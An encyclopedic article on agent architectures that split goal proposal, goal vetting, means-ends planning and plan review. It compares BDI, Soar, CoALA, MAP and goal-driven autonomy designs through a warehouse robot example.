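# Agent architectures that separate goal proposal, goal vetting, planning and plan review

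## Deliberative agents and the four jobs

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each step. Many robots and computer programs are agents. An agent architecture is the internal design of such a system, meaning its parts, the job of each part, and how the parts exchange information.

One family of architectures gives four jobs to four separate parts. A goal proposer suggests goals the agent might pursue. Goal vetting decides whether to adopt, postpone, change or reject each candidate goal. Means-ends planning finds actions that lead from the present state to an adopted goal. Plan review checks a partial or finished plan before the agent carries it out. Many systems merge some of these jobs or leave one to a human operator.

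### Agents, goals, intentions and plans

Researchers have never settled on one definition of "agent". *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) lists four properties. An agent operates without direct human intervention (autonomy), exchanges messages with other agents or people (social ability), responds in good time to changes around it (reactivity) and takes the initiative in pursuit of goals (pro-activeness). Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, still found no widely accepted definition. OpenAI's definition emphasizes getting tasks done independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasizes language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, complains that the recent vocabulary of "agentic AI" mostly renames ideas the older literature had already worked out. A language-model agent is a program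 in which a large language model chooses actions and calls tools. Botti has a point about architecture at least, since the designer of such a program still has to decide where its goals come from and who or what checks its plans.

A goal is a state of affairs that the agent may try to bring about (a parcel on the doorstep) or maintain (a room at 20 degrees). An intention is a goal or plan to which the agent has committed itself. *Practical Reasoning Agents* (Payne, 2013), a set of university lecture slides, illustrates this commitment with an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A person's wish to play basketball this afternoon competes with everything else they want to do, but once they intend to play, the matter is settled and they normally stop weighing the pros and cons. An agent with an intention must also work out how to carry it out, and cannot adopt other intentions that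 conflict with it. Intending to do something does not mean intending every foreseen side effect, so someone who intends to visit the dentist and expects pain does not thereby intend the pain.

AI researchers mostly use "plan" to mean a sequence of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, which change the state of the world. Payne gives an exact test of whether a plan is correct. Let B₀ be the agent's beliefs at the start, and let Bⱼ be its beliefs after it has updated them for the effects of the first j actions. A plan of n actions is correct if, for every j from 1 to n, the preconditions of action j follow from Bⱼ₋₁, and if the goal follows from Bₙ. The test refers only to the agent's beliefs, so a plan can pass it and still fail in the world because a belief in B₀ was false or has since become false.

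Philosophers of action tend to mean something stronger by "plan". *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988), which sketches an agent architecture, reserves the word for plans an agent has adopted and treats the rest as recipes the agent knows about. Adopted plans are usually partial. A person may decide to pick up a book on the way home and leave open which route to take or which card to pay with. Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* argues that such partial plans settle practical questions about the future, and so pose further problems about means, but also filter the possible solutions. Both senses of "plan" are useful, because the planner outputs a plan in the weaker sense of a sequence of actions, and the agent intends to carry it out only once it adopts it.

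### Reactive, deliberative and hybrid agents

A deliberative agent represents the world and its goals explicitly and reasons about what to do before acting. Wooldridge and Jennings defined the term more narrowly, requiring a symbolic model of the world and decisions made by logical or logic-like reasoning over the symbols. The broader definition can include language-model agents, which represent tasks largely in ordinary text.

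A reactive agent has no central model of this kind. Simple rules connect what it senses to what it does, as in the mobile robots that Rodney Brooks built at MIT. Hybrid agents combine a fast reactive part with a slower deliberative part, sometimes in a stack of three layers. The reactive part often takes precedence when something urgent happens.

Many useful machines don't deliberate. The textbook *Automated Planning and Acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso) describes vacuum-cleaning and lawn-mowing robots that cope well with a reasonable range of floors and lawns, but may stop working properly on a slippery floor or a steep slope. The designer has done the deliberating in advance for that range, and a person has to take over outside it. Similarly, *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Nau, 2025) describes warehouse robots from Kiva Systems, now part of Amazon Robotics, which follow bar-code stickers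 on the floor to a portable shelving unit, slide underneath, lift it and carry it to a human worker. The engineers have made the building so predictable that the robots can carry out each action without further deliberation. Deliberation becomes more useful as the tasks and surroundings that an agent must handle on its own become more varied.

### A warehouse robot at 14:00

Consider, then, a robot in a less tidy warehouse. At 14:00 it has 30 units of charge in its battery, and it must bring four pallets to the loading dock by 15:00. The costs are these:

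| | Battery units | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing one pallet to the dock | 6 | 10 |
| Returning to the charger | 4 | not counted towards the deadline |
| Whole job: four pallets and the return | 28 | 40 |
| Cleaning a spill | 5 | 15 |
| Recharging | – | 15 |

The job fits, with 2 units and 20 minutes to spare. At 14:00 the robot makes a plan that runs through aisle 3. At 14:01 a sensor reports a spill there.

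### Why the four jobs are different questions

The goal proposer lists the goals the robot could pursue. Before the sensor report, the only candidate was the delivery. Now there are several, including cleaning up the spill and recharging early to have more energy available. A candidate does not have to be a good idea to be listed. Omitting a goal is a more serious failure than including a bad one, because vetting, planning and review work only on what they receive. If nothing turns the sensor report into a possible goal, the robot may choose perfectly among its other candidates and still leave a hazard on the floor.

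Goal vetting decides which goals the robot should pursue. The battery holds 30 units. Cleaning the spill takes 5 and the delivery takes 28, so the robot could do either one, but together they take 33. A planner that considers each goal separately would find a workable plan for each. The conflict appears only when something compares the goals with each other and with the total budget, and resolving it requires a judgment about which goal matters more. Vetting can also change a goal instead of accepting or rejecting it. The robot might postpone the cleaning until after 15:00, or ask a human cleaner to do it.

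The planner works out how the agent can reach a goal. It can do this very well without any information about whether the goal is worth having, so it would search just as thoroughly for a route to the wrong dock.

The last job, plan review, is to check whether this particular plan is fit to carry out. The 14:00 plan assumed that aisle 3 was usable, and at 14:01 there is reason to doubt that. Plan review has to catch cases like this, where the robot should not simply execute the plan even though the goal is still good and the planner reasoned correctly from what the robot believed at 14:00.

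Although the questions differ, an agent may not be able to answer them strictly in order. The vetting above relied on the figure of 28 units, which nobody can know without first working out roughly how the robot would do the job. Bratman and colleagues argue that a rational agent needs both means-ends reasoning and the weighing of alternatives, and that its architecture has to specify how the two interact. Separate parts therefore need to pass estimates back as well as results forward.

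Payne's slides show how a program can separate the four jobs. The control loop takes in a new observation and revises the agent's beliefs. A function called *options* then generates possible goals from the agent's beliefs and current intentions, *filter* chooses among them, and *plan* finds a sequence of actions. The agent performs the first action, observes again, and calls *sound*, which tests whether the rest of the plan is still correct for the intention given the updated beliefs. If it is not, the agent plans again. These functions correspond closely to the four jobs, except that *sound* runs only after the first action, so nothing independent of the planner tests the plan before the agent acts. Because *sound* reads the same beliefs as *plan*, it can detect changes the agent has noticed but not beliefs that were false all along.

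Other designers divide the work differently. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018), an overview of research on agents that can choose and change their own objectives, describes a cycle in which an agent formulates a goal, selects it, expands it into several possible plans, commits to one of them and dispatches it for execution. This makes choosing between plans a separate step. The agent monitors the result during execution, and if it finds a discrepancy, it may continue, repair the plan, postpone the goal or drop it. The division into four jobs is therefore a convenience. A designer could defend five or six, though it would be harder to defend treating all the work as one question.

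### What planning and decision theory take as given

Two large bodies of theory deal with rational action, but neither covers all four jobs.

In classical AI planning, the task is to find a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to a goal state, given a model of the available actions. Aha notes that in this formulation nobody monitors the execution of the plan and the agent cannot change its goal. The goal is proposed and vetted beforehand, usually by the person who enters it. Wooldridge and Jennings remarked in 1995 that most AI work assumed a single, well-defined goal and that there was very little work on how an agent might generate goals. Planning researchers have since loosened these assumptions. In continual planning, a human operator can add goals while the agent is running, and in oversubscription planning, the planner must choose which of several conflicting goals to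 attempt.

Decision theory approaches the matter from the other side. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, an introduction for philosophers, uses the example of whether to spend a year living on a boat. There are two actions (go, or stay at home) and two states of the world (the boat is seaworthy, or it is not). The agent gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it would be, and each state a probability. The expected utility of an action A is then

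EU(A) = p(S₁)·u(O₁) + … + p(Sₘ)·u(Oₘ),

where S₁ to Sₘ are the possible states and O₁ to Oₘ are the outcomes of A in each of them. If the boat has an even chance of being seaworthy, and going is worth 200 with a sound boat and 20 with a bad one, then going has an expected utility of 0.5·200 + 0.5·20 = 110. Staying is worth 100 in either case. The theory recommends going.

The calculation answers a real question, but only after somebody has written down the rows. If a three-month trip would have been better than either row, the arithmetic won't show it. Thoma states that expected utility theory applies only to choices that already have the form of a decision problem, and that it prescribes nothing about the content of an agent's ends. The theory doesn't supply the means either. Bratman and colleagues observe that a list of competing alternatives presupposes a completed means-ends analysis,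 since each alternative has to be something the agent could actually do. Experimental psychology has also neglected where options come from. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, point out that most empirical studies of decisions give people a set of options, although in everyday life there is usually nobody offering a choice between A, B and C.

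How much the missing jobs matter depends on the setting. Aha grants that reasoning about goals would shrink to looking up the answer if a designer could supply a complete table assigning the right goal to every situation the agent might meet. Nobody can write such a table for a rich enough environment. In *La VIDA*, a proposal for an agent with a motivation system, Addison similarly argues that an agent running for a long time in uncertain surroundings will meet situations that invalidate the goals it was given and offer little guidance about new ones.

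### Resource bounds: the world changes during deliberation

The discussion of the robot has so far ignored resource bounds, which are the limits on the time, memory and computation that real agents have for reasoning. Some planning and reasoning algorithms can take impractically long on hard problems, and it is difficult to guarantee a useful answer by a fixed time. Bratman and colleagues point out that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine the assumptions behind its deliberation. Early planning systems avoided this problem by assuming that the starting state would not change until execution began.

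Suppose the robot's planner had needed ninety seconds instead of finishing at once. It would have delivered its route through aisle 3 at 14:01:30, half a minute after the spill report, and that route might well have been the best one for the warehouse at 14:00. Payne's slides call it calculative rationality when an agent arrives at the choice that would have been optimal when it last observed the world. Faster computers shorten the delay but do not remove it, and harder problems tend to lengthen it again.

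An agent can respond by thinking less. Thoma raises the possibility that an agent should sometimes solve a simplified version of its decision problem, even when it is fairly certain that the full version would give a different answer, because the simple answer may be close enough and the saved deliberation may outweigh the difference. Ghallab and colleagues say something similar about robots, for which a minor mistake and a second attempt often take less effort than extensive modelling and thorough deliberation. That advice suits minor mistakes, such as a gripper missing a door handle, better than serious ones, such as a robot dropping a pallet.

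The warehouse robot had 20 minutes to spare at 14:00, and any time it spends deliberating about the spill comes out of the same 20 minutes it would use for cleaning or recharging. If it stood still deliberating until 14:25 and then correctly decided to deliver all four pallets first, it would have only 35 minutes left for a 40-minute job.

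## Choosing how to divide the work

A designer who wants to keep the warehouse robot from spending all of its spare 20 minutes deliberating can start from several published designs. They divide the work differently, and most have no separate part for at least one of the four jobs.

### Existing plans as a filter

Bratman and colleagues built their 1988 architecture around the shortage of time for reasoning. The agent keeps a record of its beliefs, its desires and the plans it has adopted, along with a library of recipes for achieving particular effects. Four processes do the practical reasoning:

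- The means-ends reasoner proposes ways to carry out plans the agent has already adopted.
- The opportunity analyzer proposes options in response to changes in the agent's surroundings, whether or not they serve an existing plan.
- The compatibility filter screens out options that conflict with existing plans.
- The deliberation process weighs the surviving options against each other and produces intentions.

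Suppose a person has decided to read a certain book today but has no copy. Her plan has a gap, so the means-ends reasoner proposes borrowing the book from the library or buying it at the bookstore. The compatibility filter checks both options against her other plans. If the library trip would make her miss a meeting, the filter removes it. If both trips fit, both go on to the deliberation process, which might choose the bookstore because it is on her way. Buying the book there then becomes an intention within her larger plan to read it. The new intention also has gaps, such as how to pay, which the means-ends reasoner can fill later.

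The option of cleaning up the spill comes from the opportunity analyzer, which creates it from the sensor report at 14:01. A filter that adds up battery units finds that the robot doesn't have enough charge for both the cleaning and the delivery it already intends, so it removes the option. Bratman and colleagues suggest a different test that also takes little computation, which checks only whether actions overlap in time and space. Cleaning takes 15 minutes and the robot has 20 to spare, so their test could let the option through, and the deliberation process would have to detect the battery problem. They call a filter "leaky" if it lets incompatible options through and "clogged" if it blocks compatible ones, and they think an imperfect filter can still be useful. A filter override can send a blocked option to deliberation when it looks important enough.

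Filtering an option must take less effort than deliberating about it, and how much less depends on how many options survive the filter. Suppose n options arrive, filtering one takes effort f, deliberating about one takes effort d, and a fraction s of the options survives the filter. Filtering first takes n(f + sd) in total, while deliberating about everything takes nd, so the filter saves effort only if f < (1 − s)d. If half the options survive, filtering an option must take less than half as much effort as deliberating about it. This calculation leaves out the loss from any good options that an overly strict filter rejects.

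Existing plans narrow later reasoning in other ways too. A person who intends to attend a meeting can arrange other things on the assumption that she will be there. This works only if she doesn't keep reopening the decision, so Bratman and colleagues want plans to be fairly stable.

They also want plans to be partial, because agents know too little about the future for detailed long-range plans to be worth the effort. Leaving the means open also avoids needless conflicts. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan to buy the book by some unspecified means. If the robot has not yet chosen a route for the fourth pallet at 14:00, the spill cannot disrupt that part of its plan. The agent can leave such gaps open only until further delay would put the plan at risk.

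The opportunity analyzer proposes goals, the filter and deliberation process vet them, and the means-ends reasoner does the planning. These roles match the four jobs only loosely, because the architecture sends both goals (cleaning the spill) and means (going to the bookstore) through the same filter and deliberation process.

The architecture has no component for plan review. The filter tests whether a new option fits the existing plans, but no process in the outline tests whether an existing plan still works. Nothing would therefore detect the problem with the robot's route through aisle 3. Bratman and colleagues list monitoring earlier plans among the procedures a designer would still have to supply. If an added monitor detected the problem, the rest of the architecture could deal with it, because the delivery would then lack a means and the means-ends reasoner would look for another route.

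### The belief-desire-intention loop

The 1988 design belongs to a family that researchers call belief-desire-intention (BDI) architectures. Rens and Moodley (2018), in *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching*, give a basic control loop for the family, adapted from Wooldridge. In slightly simplified form it runs:

```
beliefs, intentions = initial values
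while running:
    percept    = sense()
    beliefs    = update(beliefs, percept)
    desires    = wish(beliefs, intentions)
    intentions = focus(beliefs, desires, intentions)
    plan       = find_plan(beliefs, intentions)
    execute(plan)
```

Here *wish* proposes goals and *focus* vets them, as *options* and *filter* do in Payne's version. In a traditional BDI agent, *find_plan* looks up a plan that a programmer wrote, so people do most of the means-ends planning before the agent starts. This lets the agent act quickly, but its stored plans are usually not optimal, and the library may not have a plan that fits the situation.

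The loop never reviews the plan before *execute* runs it. How much this matters depends on how long *execute* takes. If it runs the whole plan, a robot that starts at 14:00 does not read its sensors again until 14:40, even though the spill report arrived at 14:01. If it performs one action per pass, and bringing one pallet counts as one action, the robot reads the report at 14:10.

Rens and Moodley mention several refinements, including a function that decides whether to deliberate again and a test of whether the current intention is still achievable. That test would not catch the problem in aisle 3, because the robot could still deliver the pallets by another route even though its plan was wrong. Payne's function *sound* is closer to plan review because it tests the plan itself.

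### Soar: propose, evaluate, select

Both designs so far have a fixed place for planning. Soar plans only when it gets stuck. It is a cognitive architecture, meaning general-purpose machinery for building agents that remember, reason and learn, and it dates from the early 1980s. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, explains that Soar treats every action or reasoning step as an "operator". Separate if-then rules propose operators, evaluate them and apply them. One decision cycle goes like this:

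1. New information from the senses and from long-term memory enters working memory, the agent's record of its current situation.
2. Rules propose operators that suit the situation. Other rules record preferences among them, such as "A is better than B" or "reject C".
3. A fixed procedure reads the preferences and selects one operator.
4. Further rules apply the selected operator, by changing working memory or by creating a command for the motors.
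5. Soar sends out any commands, and the cycle starts again.

In Laird's example, an agent has to build a tower of blocks in a particular place. One rule proposes moving stacked blocks onto the table, and another rejects any move that would take a block off the unfinished tower. A programmer can add the second rule without changing the first.

Sometimes the rules don't determine what the agent should do next. They may propose no operator, propose several without saying which is better, or lead the agent to select an operator it doesn't know how to apply. Soar treats each of these as an impasse and creates a substate, a separate workspace whose goal is to resolve the impasse. The same decision cycle runs inside the substate, which can reach an impasse of its own and create another substate. The agent can use a substate to plan. For example, if it cannot choose between two operators, it can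 simulate each one and compare the results.

Suppose at 14:01 the robot's rules propose fetching the next pallet and cleaning the spill, with no preference between them. In the substate the robot simulates both. Cleaning first would leave 25 battery units for a 28-unit job, so the substate produces a preference for fetching the pallet, and the impasse ends. Soar then identifies the facts this result depended on and stores them as the conditions of a new rule, a process called chunking. In the same circumstances, the robot will now prefer the pallet without running a simulation. Laird writes that the current method makes such rules correct relative to the reasoning in the substate. If that reasoning used a wrong figure for the battery power cleaning uses, the new rule will preserve the mistake.

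Soar's steps apply to operators, which are not quite the same as goals. A large operator such as "clean the room" works much like a goal, since selecting it creates a substate in which the agent finds smaller operators to carry it out. But Soar has no fixed format for goals. According to its manual, a goal may exist only implicitly, in rules that recognize when the task is complete. In the manual's blocks program, a single rule detects the finished tower and halts the system. A goal in this form is hard to vet because other parts of the program have no explicit description of it to examine.

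Soar has no separate plan reviewer either. It repeatedly checks whether the selected operator is still the best choice, so it can react when a single step becomes unsuitable. A programmer who wants the agent to check a whole plan has to write rules for that. Some other architectures have a separate module for reasoning about the agent's own reasoning, but Soar uses the same cycle for everything, which Laird presents as a deliberate choice.

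### What language-model agents took over

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies this cycle to language models. It compares a language model to a large collection of if-then rules with probabilities attached, because the model makes some continuations of a text more likely than others. Control structures that once organized rules might therefore also organize calls to a language model. In the paper's framework, CoALA, an agent has working memory and long-term memory, and it acts on the outside world or on its own memory. It repeatedly proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and executes it.

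Many agents of the time used little of the framework's cycle. SayCan, a kitchen robot system, evaluated a fixed list of 551 skills. ReAct reasoned once and then generated a single action, with no evaluation or selection. Tree of Thoughts used all three planning steps, but on puzzles and writing tasks where its only external action was to submit an answer. Voyager, an agent for the game Minecraft, proposed its own objectives, wrote code to achieve them and used feedback from the game to judge whether it had succeeded. Sumers and colleagues describe no step in which Voyager considered whether an objective was worth adopting.

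That omission follows from the framework, in which the agent proposes and evaluates actions, while goals are part of working memory. CoALA allows plan review but doesn't require it. An agent may simulate a candidate action, look for defects and revise it before acting.

Later work tried to fill gaps in CoALA. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) pointed to human oversight and collaboration as gaps. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with CoALA, objected that CoALA did not explain how to build the agents it described. It proposed an "agent template", a directed graph whose nodes are language models or tools and whose edges show which outputs go where. A node runs after all the nodes that feed into it have finished. The graph has no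 loops, so a reviewer cannot return a faulty plan to the planner within one pass. The template has to output the reviewer's objection as text and take it as input on the next pass.

The Modular Agentic Planner (MAP) divides the work among six modules: a decomposer that splits up the task, an actor that proposes actions, a monitor that looks for errors, a predictor, an evaluator and an orchestrator. The design draws on theories of the brain's prefrontal cortex and achieves strong results on planning benchmarks such as Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. MAP plans and checks its own proposals, but it takes the overall goal as given.

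Other recent designs also tend to leave the goal to the user. *AgentArcEval* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a reference architecture for agents built on large pretrained models. Goals typically arrive in a person's prompt, although some systems try to anticipate them from screen recordings or eye movements. The architecture gives more attention to plan review. The agent, another model or a person can criticize the plan, and guardrails limit what the agent may do. *Agentic Design Patterns* (2026) does include a form of goal vetting. Its Selector chooses, ranks and adapts goals, its Planner breaks them into steps, its Deliberator picks a concrete action for each step, and its Executor carries out the actions and collects feedback.

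An agent's diagram can use names from older systems even if the agent doesn't work like them. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compared ten older architectures with modern software and asked whether each mechanism controls what happens next. For instance, passing a task from one agent to another resembles a BDI intention only if the system records a lasting commitment and has a rule for reconsidering it. By this test, "deliver four pallets" on a to-do list is an intention only if the program also has a rule for what should happen to that entry when the spill report arrives.

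Fan and Lan found prototypes with explicit intentions and automatic responses to deviations from them, but no single portable system that could continue, reconsider, delegate, suspend and abandon a commitment. They also found none with Soar's full sequence of a specific type of impasse, a protected workspace and a reusable rule. Their ratings are provisional and come from a single coder.

*CogRec* (2025), which is not among the systems they name, comes close to Soar's sequence because it uses Soar itself. When this recommendation agent reaches an impasse, it queries a language model, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule. The agent then need not repeat the query, but a bad answer could also become permanent. The design is also in some tension with Laird's explanation that chunking requires decisions in the substate to give the same result every time, since a language model may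 answer the same question differently.

### Proposing and promoting

Oliver Sourbut's scheme is more abstract than any of these designs. It divides one moment of deliberation into three steps: the system generates candidate proposals, promotes or demotes them according to some criterion, and acts on the result. Often the system scores each proposal and acts on the highest-scoring one. In other cases it keeps all the proposals but changes their weights, much as natural selection makes some gene variants more common without immediately eliminating the rest. A reaction is the limiting case with only one proposal.

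The scheme applies to animals and bureaucracies as well as software, so it doesn't specify which parts a programmer should build. It does help show how the four jobs are related. Proposing and vetting goals is one round of proposing and promoting, and finding and reviewing plans for the adopted goal is another. Sourbut pays little attention to where the system's goals come from, but he puts more emphasis than usual on the quality of the proposals. That quality matters for routes as much as for goals, because even careful ranking can't select a route that was never proposed.

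Promotion also differs somewhat from plan review, because a ranking always has a winner, even when every candidate is bad. A reviewer must be able to reject all the candidates and have new ones generated. In CoALA, the selection step can reject every candidate and return to the proposal step.

### Separate parts or one learned policy

A designer might reasonably ask whether to have separate parts at all. The alternative is a single learned policy that maps the agent's observations to its actions and is trained as a whole.

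Separating an agent's parts can reduce the computation needed for reasoning, because simple programs can handle easy questions. A line of code can add up the robot's battery units, whereas Sumers and colleagues point out that language-model calls are slow and take a lot of computation. They recommend using ordinary code sparingly, for general procedures that make up for a model's weaknesses. Hand-written rules are easy to read but tend to fail in situations that the programmer didn't anticipate.

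Repairs can also be limited to one part of the system. If the robot gets a larger battery, a programmer can change one figure in the filter without changing the route planner. An agent can likewise repair part of a plan while carrying it out. Fan and Lan describe GraSP, a system that breaks a task into steps with explicit preconditions and effects and verifies each step. When a step fails, GraSP first tries a limited repair that keeps the verified progress, and replans the whole task only if that repair fails. A robot using this method could replace the stretch through aisle 3 and keep the rest of its plan.

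The hand-offs between parts also leave a record. If the robot never cleans the spill, an engineer can check whether the proposer missed the spill, the filter blocked the goal of cleaning it, or the deliberation process ranked that goal too low. With a single policy, all three failures look the same from outside. Liu and colleagues count interpretability among the main advantages of their templates. When the parts are language models, however, the record shows what one part passed to the next but not how the model arrived at it.

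However, every hand-off can lose information. Sumers and colleagues give the example of an agent that converts images into text before reasoning about them. A model that takes in images directly avoids this loss, but it ties perception and reasoning together, which makes both harder to update. The robot's planner might receive only the words "spill in aisle 3" when the camera image showed a small puddle by the wall that the robot could easily drive around.

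A single policy also allows joint optimization, in which training adjusts the whole system towards the final result. Parts that each do well by their own measure can still work badly together. For instance, a proposer trained to miss nothing may send more candidates than the vetting process can handle. Rens and Moodley describe a similar advantage in agents that optimize a single reward while allowing for uncertain actions and noisy sensors. Such an agent can collect gas while avoiding damp ground to prevent rust. A BDI agent has to switch between the two aims or attach "avoid damp ground" to every other goal.

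The single reward also prevents the agent from setting one objective aside for a while to pursue another, and finding the optimal policy is usually computationally infeasible. Rens and Moodley therefore combine the two approaches. Their agent keeps a list of goals, each with a level of desire that rises at each update by 1 minus the degree to which the goal is satisfied. For example, a goal that is 0.8 satisfied gains 0.2. The agent uses these levels to help decide which goals to pursue, and a reward-based planner works out the actions. The combination proved feasible in simulations.

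The benefit of separate parts may also depend on how capable the models are. In 2023 Sumers and colleagues imagined a future model that could list its options, simulate them and keep its entire memory within one long text, and a later model that could do all this without writing anything down. They thought both were unlikely in the immediate future. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 can now do part of what the first model would do, because they are trained to work through problems in long written chains of thought. Liu and colleagues describe these reasoning models as templates with just one module.

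There is little evidence on which approach performs better. Fan and Lan explicitly make no general claim that the older mechanisms improve performance, and Liu and colleagues argue mostly from examples of designs that worked. But it is easier to give a system of separate parts some of the advantages of a single learned policy than to do the reverse. Designers can optimize the separate parts as a whole, and Liu and colleagues cite successful attempts using reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, though they object that this is laborious and ignores known solutions. Designers can also reduce the information lost between parts by passing on the image along with its description. It is much harder to recover a readable list of rejected goals from a policy that never produced one.

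Separation is most worthwhile before the agent adopts a goal and before it acts on a plan, because a person or another program may need to step in at those points. Using one model for both proposing goals and planning does less harm, as long as something outside that model can reject its goals and plans.

The table shows where each design handles the four jobs. The 1988 architecture and the basic BDI loop vet goals but have no part that reviews a plan before the agent acts. MAP and the architecture of Lu and colleagues check plans in some form but have no separate part for vetting goals.

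| Design | Proposing goals | Vetting goals | Planning the means | Reviewing the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bratman and colleagues | Opportunity analyzer | Compatibility filter and deliberation process | Means-ends reasoner | Missing; left to the designer |
| Basic BDI loop in Rens and Moodley | *wish* | *focus* | *find_plan*, from a stored library | Missing |
| Soar, in Laird | Proposal rules, for operators | Evaluation rules and selection, for operators | Simulation in substates, after an impasse | No fixed part; rechecks the current operator |
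| CoALA, in Sumers and colleagues | No fixed part; Voyager proposes its own objectives | Missing; evaluation applies to actions | Propose, evaluate and select | Optional simulation and revision |
| MAP, in Liu and colleagues | Goal given; decomposer splits up the task | Missing | Actor, predictor and evaluator | Monitor |
| Lu and colleagues | Usually the user | No separate part; guardrails set limits | Reasoning and planning component | The agent itself, another model or a person |
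| *Agentic Design Patterns* | No separate part | Selector | Planner and Deliberator | No separate part |
| Sourbut's scheme | Proposal, applied to goals | Promotion, applied to goals | Proposal, applied to plans | Promotion, if it can reject every plan |
| One learned policy | No separate part | No separate part | No separate part | No separate part |

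## Proposing goals without flooding the agent

Most of the designs in the table above take their goals from a user or don't specify where goals come from. An agent that works alone for hours needs other sources. These can soon produce more candidate goals than the agent has time to consider, so the designer has to provide a way to generate goals and a way to hold most of them back.

### Where candidate goals come from

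The robot's delivery began as a request from a person who wanted four pallets at the dock by 15:00. Requests are the easiest goals to recognize, because somebody has already put them into words. *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy* (Norman, 1997) describes a simulated warehouse robot whose customers write their requests in an order book. Before deciding whether to turn a request into a goal, the robot checks whether the customer is reliable and whether the order would make a profit.

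Other goals come from standing motives. Norman treats hunger as a motive that produces goals, such as having eaten by one o'clock. That goal ends when the person eats or gives up on lunch, but the motive remains and will produce another goal by the evening. A robot's need for battery charge works the same way. Because each goal has a limited life, Norman's system records the state of affairs to bring about, its importance, the earliest time at which acting is worthwhile, an estimate of how long it will take, and a deadline.

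Some goals recur so regularly that the agent can generate them without reasoning, which Norman calls replenishment. When the robot finishes or drops a recurring goal, a simple rule creates the next one, either a fixed period later or according to a timetable. The choice matters when the robot is late. Suppose a customer collects an order every Friday at 10:00, and one week the robot finishes it at 10:30. A timetable would keep the next deadline at 10:00, but a fixed period of one week would move it to 10:30, and the robot would be late again.

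Replenishment saves computation, but Norman also wants it so that the robot finds out about new orders. The robot can read the order book only when it is in the office, so a new order produces no event that it could notice from elsewhere in the building. It therefore has to generate the goal of checking the book at intervals. The rules may also need changing, for example if a regular customer stops paying or a product starts selling faster. Norman sketches a process for revising them but leaves the details to later research.

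Surprises can also prompt new goals. Norman's robot detects them with "demons", small tests that fire when a listed set of facts holds and do no reasoning. The opportunity analyzer of Bratman and colleagues serves a similar purpose. Both require the designer to have some idea in advance of which events matter.

### Goal-driven autonomy

An agent can also notice a surprise by comparing what happens with what it expected to happen. Goal-driven autonomy, which Aha and his colleagues used as the starting point for their research, is built around this comparison. The planner produces a plan, a₁ to aₙ, together with a list of expectations, χ₁ to χₙ, where χᵢ describes the states the agent expects after action aᵢ. While the agent carries out the plan, it goes through four steps:

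1. **Detect a discrepancy.** The agent compares its observations with χᵢ. The robot's 14:00 plan included the expectation that aisle 3 would be clear, and at 14:01 the sensor reports liquid on the floor.
2. **Explain it.** The agent forms a hypothesis about the cause. A container on a shelf may be leaking, or the robot's own pallet may be, or there may be a smear on the sensor.
3. **Formulate a goal.** The agent uses the discrepancy, the explanation and the current state to generate a goal. If a container has leaked, the goal might be a dry floor in aisle 3.
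4. **Manage the pending goals.** The agent adds the new goal to those already waiting, changes the list if necessary, and selects the next goal to give to the planner. The robot now has both the delivery and the cleaning on its list.

The second step determines which goal the agent formulates. If the robot's own pallet is leaking, cleaning aisle 3 will achieve little, because the robot will leave a trail of liquid all the way to the dock. If the sensor is dirty, the robot should clean the sensor. An agent that went straight from detecting liquid to mopping would propose the wrong goal in both cases.

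Aha's group applied the approach to unmanned underwater vehicles. The vehicles' sonar gives a poor picture of their surroundings, and they may be out of contact with their operators for weeks, so nobody is available to supply a new goal when something unexpected happens.

However, because the approach depends on violated expectations, it misses problems that the agent correctly predicted. The robot's plan takes its battery from 30 units to 24, 18, 12 and 6 as it delivers the pallets, then to 2 when it returns to the charger. A margin of 2 units is thin, but if everything goes to plan, each reading will match its expectation, and the robot will not propose recharging early unless a standing motive prompts it to.

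Expectations can also be too exact. If the robot expects each pallet to take exactly ten minutes, a trip that takes five seconds longer counts as a discrepancy and may lead to a new goal. Goal-driven autonomy does not prescribe an algorithm for any of its steps, so the designer has to decide how large a deviation counts as a discrepancy. It also does not explicitly represent constraints on goals or ways of suspending them, so Aha's group developed a fuller goal life cycle.

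### Insistence and the attention threshold

The philosopher Aaron Sloman and his student Luc Beaudoin started from the problem of too many goals. In their work, motives arise asynchronously, that is, at any moment, whatever the agent is thinking about. Beaudoin's 1994 thesis used the example of a robot nursemaid in charge of a simulated nursery. The nursemaid has one movable "eye" that can see only one room at a time, while the other rooms keep changing. A new problem can come into view while the nursemaid is still planning how to deal with the last one.

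Just considering a goal takes resources that the agent may need for something else. *A proposal for a study of motive processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) therefore gives each goal an "insistence" value, a rough measure of its importance and urgency. If a goal's insistence is high enough to pass a filter's threshold, the goal "surfaces" and the agent deliberates about it. Otherwise the agent carries on with what it was doing. The threshold varies with the situation and rises when the agent is busy.

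This mechanism became part of H-CogAff, an architecture that Sloman's group proposed as a model of human-like agents. *Mental Perturbance* (Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska, 2020) describes its three layers. The reactive layer perceives, acts and generates motives in many parallel processes. The management layer deliberates, plans and decides, but can deal with only a few things at once. The meta-management layer monitors and directs the management layer, for instance by postponing consideration of a goal. The filter sits between the reactive layer and the other two. In one of the paper's examples, a hungry agent detects a rare source of energy while it is under attack. The attack has raised the filter's threshold so much that the agent may not notice its motive to approach the food.

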